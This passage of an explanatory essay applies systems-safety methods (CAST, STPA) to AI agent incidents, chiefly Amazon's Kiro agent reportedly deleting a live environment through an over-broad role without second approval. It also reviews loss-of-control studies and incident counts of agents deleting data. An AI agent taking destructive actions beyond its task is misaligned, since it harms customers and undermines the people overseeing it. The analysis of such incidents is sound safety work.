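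Both explanations of the December incident can be true. Kiro could not have deleted the environment with a narrower role, and the excess permissions would have done no harm that day if Kiro had chosen a smaller repair. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have made the same mistake, but this does not show that the agent made no difference. Whether it did depends on how often engineers and agents choose to delete a live environment in such a situation, and neither side has published evidence on this. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to blame the role. The newspaper's sources are anonymous, and outsiders can't assess how much they saw.

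### What CAST finds at each level

Deleting and rebuilding an environment is a common repair in testing, but it interrupts the service if customers are using the environment. If Kiro did choose this repair, investigators would want to know what information it had about the environment and whether it requested authorisation. If it did, they would need to see what information the engineer received in the request. If it did not, somebody had changed the default setting, and investigators would ask why.

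The engineer's process model was probably wrong too, since the role allowed more than expected. Calling this user error could make the engineer a moral crumple zone if someone else set the permissions. An investigator using CAST would ask whether anything on the screen showed the engineer what the role, and therefore Kiro, could do.

Someone had also created or changed that role, and no check found its excess permissions before Kiro used them. An agent that inherits such a role can diagnose a fault, choose the remedy and carry it out in one session. That defeats separation of duties, even if the company never assigned the agent conflicting jobs. The review rule could have restored the separation, but by the newspaper's account it did not require a second approval. The rule may have been adequate for engineers working by hand, so investigators would ask whether anyone reconsidered it when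 the company introduced Kiro.

Management's influence is harder to establish. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon's leaders set a goal of 80% weekly use of Kiro and closely tracked its adoption. Reason warned that managers get quick, clear feedback about production, while feedback about safety is intermittent and often misleading. A weekly adoption figure is quick, clear feedback. No public evidence shows that the goal led this engineer to use Kiro or skip a check, but an investigator would ask whether managers tracked excess permissions as closely as adoption.

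Amazon's explanation therefore covers the engineer and the permissions, while the newspaper's account mainly covers the tool and the missing approval. A full CAST analysis would need logs and interviews that only Amazon has. Amazon reviews incidents internally in a process it calls Correction of Error, but it publishes only about one full post-mortem a year, according to The Stack.

### The peer review Amazon added

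After the incident, Amazon introduced "numerous safeguards" but named only one, mandatory peer review for production access. This adds the second approval that was missing. A colleague who must approve an engineer's access to a live system may notice that the role is too broad, or ask why an agent needs it.

The review's effect is hard to judge because, as The Stack points out, Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents. The wording also refers to access rather than to each action, so a colleague could approve the engineer's access at nine o'clock and never see Kiro's decision at eleven to delete the environment. A review of the deletion itself would be better timed, but Anthropic's experiment with paid testers showed that reviewers often approve dangerous commands when they have many to check.

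Removing the right to delete from everyday roles would protect the service even when the reviewer is tired. Amazon may also have done this, since it did not list all its safeguards. Cost Explorer had a later problem in July 2026, when it sent customers inflated cost estimates, including one of $2.5 billion to a user who owed 19 cents. This is little evidence of whether the review works, because *An AWS billing bug sent users estimated charges* (Dina, 2026) attributes the estimates to a pricing error that has no known connection with agents or access.

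### What STPA has found in AI systems

Several researchers have used STPA to look for problems with AI before an accident happens. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) concludes that STPA can identify causes that less structured methods may miss. Mylius also cites a pilot at Google where two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in an existing service. Google judged that an earlier analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The result is encouraging for such a small effort, but it is easier to see what would have prevented an incident after it has happened.

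In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to an agent that resolves calendar clashes. In their example, the agent moves a work meeting to make room for a user's clinic appointment and tells a colleague the reason. They turned the hazards into rules that ordinary software could enforce. One rule keeps private details out of emails to people not allowed to see them. Another guards against omissions by requiring the agent to notify everyone invited whenever it moves a meeting.

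Doshi and colleagues used a program to search a formal model for violations. It found leaks without the rules and none with them, but the search covered a limited number of steps and did not test a working agent. The rules also need accurate labels for private data. When a label is uncertain, the system asks the user, which can cause consent fatigue.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to an ordinary company's situation. It models a coding agent inside a typical AI developer, with a safety team, a software engineer and the agent as controllers. One unsafe control action was ordering the agent to stop after it had done harm. This could happen even if the safety team recognised the danger, because the decision had to go through a slow procedure. A warning could also wait in a queue before the team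 saw it.

Carlucci and colleagues combined STPA with two related methods, one of which is used to find gaps in published plans. With it, they found that AI developers' safety frameworks describe four important tasks without naming anyone to do them. One of these tasks is pausing or restricting a model, although the frameworks do name someone who can expand a model's use.

The other method looks for ordinary variations that add up to a hazard. In that analysis, the agent's permissions, the review rules and the alert thresholds could loosen together, because the same pressure for productivity affects all three. This is the drift Rasmussen described, in a system that now includes an agent. Reviewers may also read the agent's explanation before its code, and then check whether the code matches the explanation rather than whether the code is correct.

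Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their study. They worked from public documents and did not observe how people do the work. Other analysts might draw a different control structure from the same documents, and the study does not estimate how likely any hazard is. Carlucci's team also used language models to suggest scenarios, which may have influenced what they considered. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) examines that kind of help by applying STPA to an AI-assisted safety tool, and finds hazards such as unlogged model calls and reports issued with unresolved errors. A company that asks an agent to do its STPA should include that agent in the control structure.

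*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) offers prompts to help analysts find causes specific to AI. The prompts do not yet fully cover systems with several agents, systems that modify themselves, or control shared between people and AI. The last gap matters because people and agents share control in most of the workflows a company would want to analyse. None of these studies compares accident rates with and without STPA, so they are stronger evidence that STPA finds plausible hazards than that it prevents accidents.

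### Whether more controls cause more accidents

Analyses like these tend to end by recommending more controls, which Perrow would have distrusted. He argued that backups and safety devices make a system more complex and encourage people to take risks. Dulac and colleagues describe one of the accidents that support him, the 1966 partial meltdown at the Fermi reactor in Michigan. A piece of metal that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant. On *Challenger*, managers relied on a second seal behind the first, but the first seal's failure led to the second's. A second AI agent that checks invoices could give a manager the same false confidence.

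Leveson and her co-authors accept most of what Perrow says about backups, but they argue that backups are only one way to make a system safer, and among the least effective. Engineers can also remove a hazard or loosen the connections between parts. Air traffic control, for example, divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake in time. Leveson and her co-authors also argue that Perrow's theory predicts accidents poorly. He classed nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash. Mining, which he ranked lower, has always been dangerous.

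For agents, this reply supports controls that remove permissions or slow actions down. A role without the right to delete is simpler than the role Kiro used. Holding small payments until the evening puts time between a mistake and its effect. Peer review and a second agent add parts that can fail, so a company needs better evidence before it relies on them.

Giving more people the authority to stop work often does little harm. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing. Leveson and colleagues explain that this works because calling off the landing makes the situation safe, and the sailor has no power to order one. A company can similarly let any clerk hold a payment. But a pilot who breaks off a landing at a busy airport may come too close to another aircraft, and stopping an agent halfway through moving a database could leave the data in two incomplete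 copies. A company has to make sure that stopping an agent is safe before it lets everyone do it.

Leveson and colleagues concede that simple, loosely connected designs are often less efficient. That loss matters more for agents than for most machines, because companies buy agents to connect systems and act quickly. Leveson is more convincing about a single payment process, where a company can choose to give up some speed. Perrow's pessimism is more convincing when a company connects dozens of agents to shared systems faster than anyone can draw the control structure.

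### What collections of incidents can show

A company that wants to know how often agents cause accidents might consult public collections of incidents. In one of the largest, *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) gathered 7,246 records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026 for the security company Cyera. They sorted the records with an AI model, then reviewed the results by hand. They verified 344 cases relevant to businesses, including 188 in which an AI system did harm without an outside attacker. The largest group they describe is 65 deletions of data or code.

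The three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, which add up to 218, not 188. Some incidents may belong to more than one category, but Halamish and Tokarev do not say so. They also list three separate incidents that each cost $47,000, which may be coincidences or retellings of one story. Their descriptions of two well-known cases are inaccurate or one-sided. They repeat the *Financial Times* account of AWS as fact, including the second outage, and write that PocketOS permanently lost some data, although Railway later recovered it.

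Cyera also benefits if readers worry about agents. It launched a product, Agent Guardian, about two months after the study, and Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) belongs to a series of posts that supports the launch. This gives Cyera a reason to define harm broadly, though it does not make the 188 cases false. Its count of disruptions includes robotaxis that stranded their passengers, which have little to do with agents in an office.

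Vendors can also influence public databases. OECD's *Rubrik Research Warns of Security Gaps* (2026), an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, summarises a security company's forecast and notes that the forecast reports no actual harm. Halamish and Tokarev took some of their records from OECD trackers, so one vendor's warning can end up in the raw data for another vendor's study. Their sorting should remove such entries, so the count of 188 after sorting is more meaningful than the 7,246 before it.

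Even a perfectly sorted collection would have selection bias, because it contains only incidents that somebody noticed, linked to an agent and made public. A deleted database is more likely to meet all three conditions than a wrong account number. Programmers also often report faults in public forums, while accountants rarely do, so coding agents are probably overrepresented. Halamish and Tokarev acknowledge that companies seldom disclose leaked data or excess permissions. The public learned of the Meta forum incident only after a news organisation saw internal documents.

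The number of reported accidents depends on three quantities:

reported accidents = *U* × *r* × *s*

where *U* is the number of tasks that agents carry out, *r* the share that end in an accident, and *s* the share of accidents that someone reports. Halamish and Tokarev found 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp increase from December, which they link to the spread of coding agents. Suppose that agents took on five times as many tasks and that people became twice as likely to report an accident. The count would rise tenfold even if agents were no more dangerous than before. Nobody knows *U* or *s* for the cases in the collection, so the count gives no accident rate. Dividing 188 by 7,246 gives 2.6%, but that is only the share of records that met Cyera's criteria.

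Collections are more useful as lists of what can go wrong. The 65 deletions give a company good reason to examine every command its agents can use to delete something, and the cases of runaway spending suggest another item for the third step of STPA. To estimate a failure rate, the company has to count its own agents' tasks as well as their failures. If reviewers carefully check 1,000 random invoices and find no false payment, the true rate is probably below about 0.3%. A company with 10,000 invoices a year could still make up to 30 false payments.
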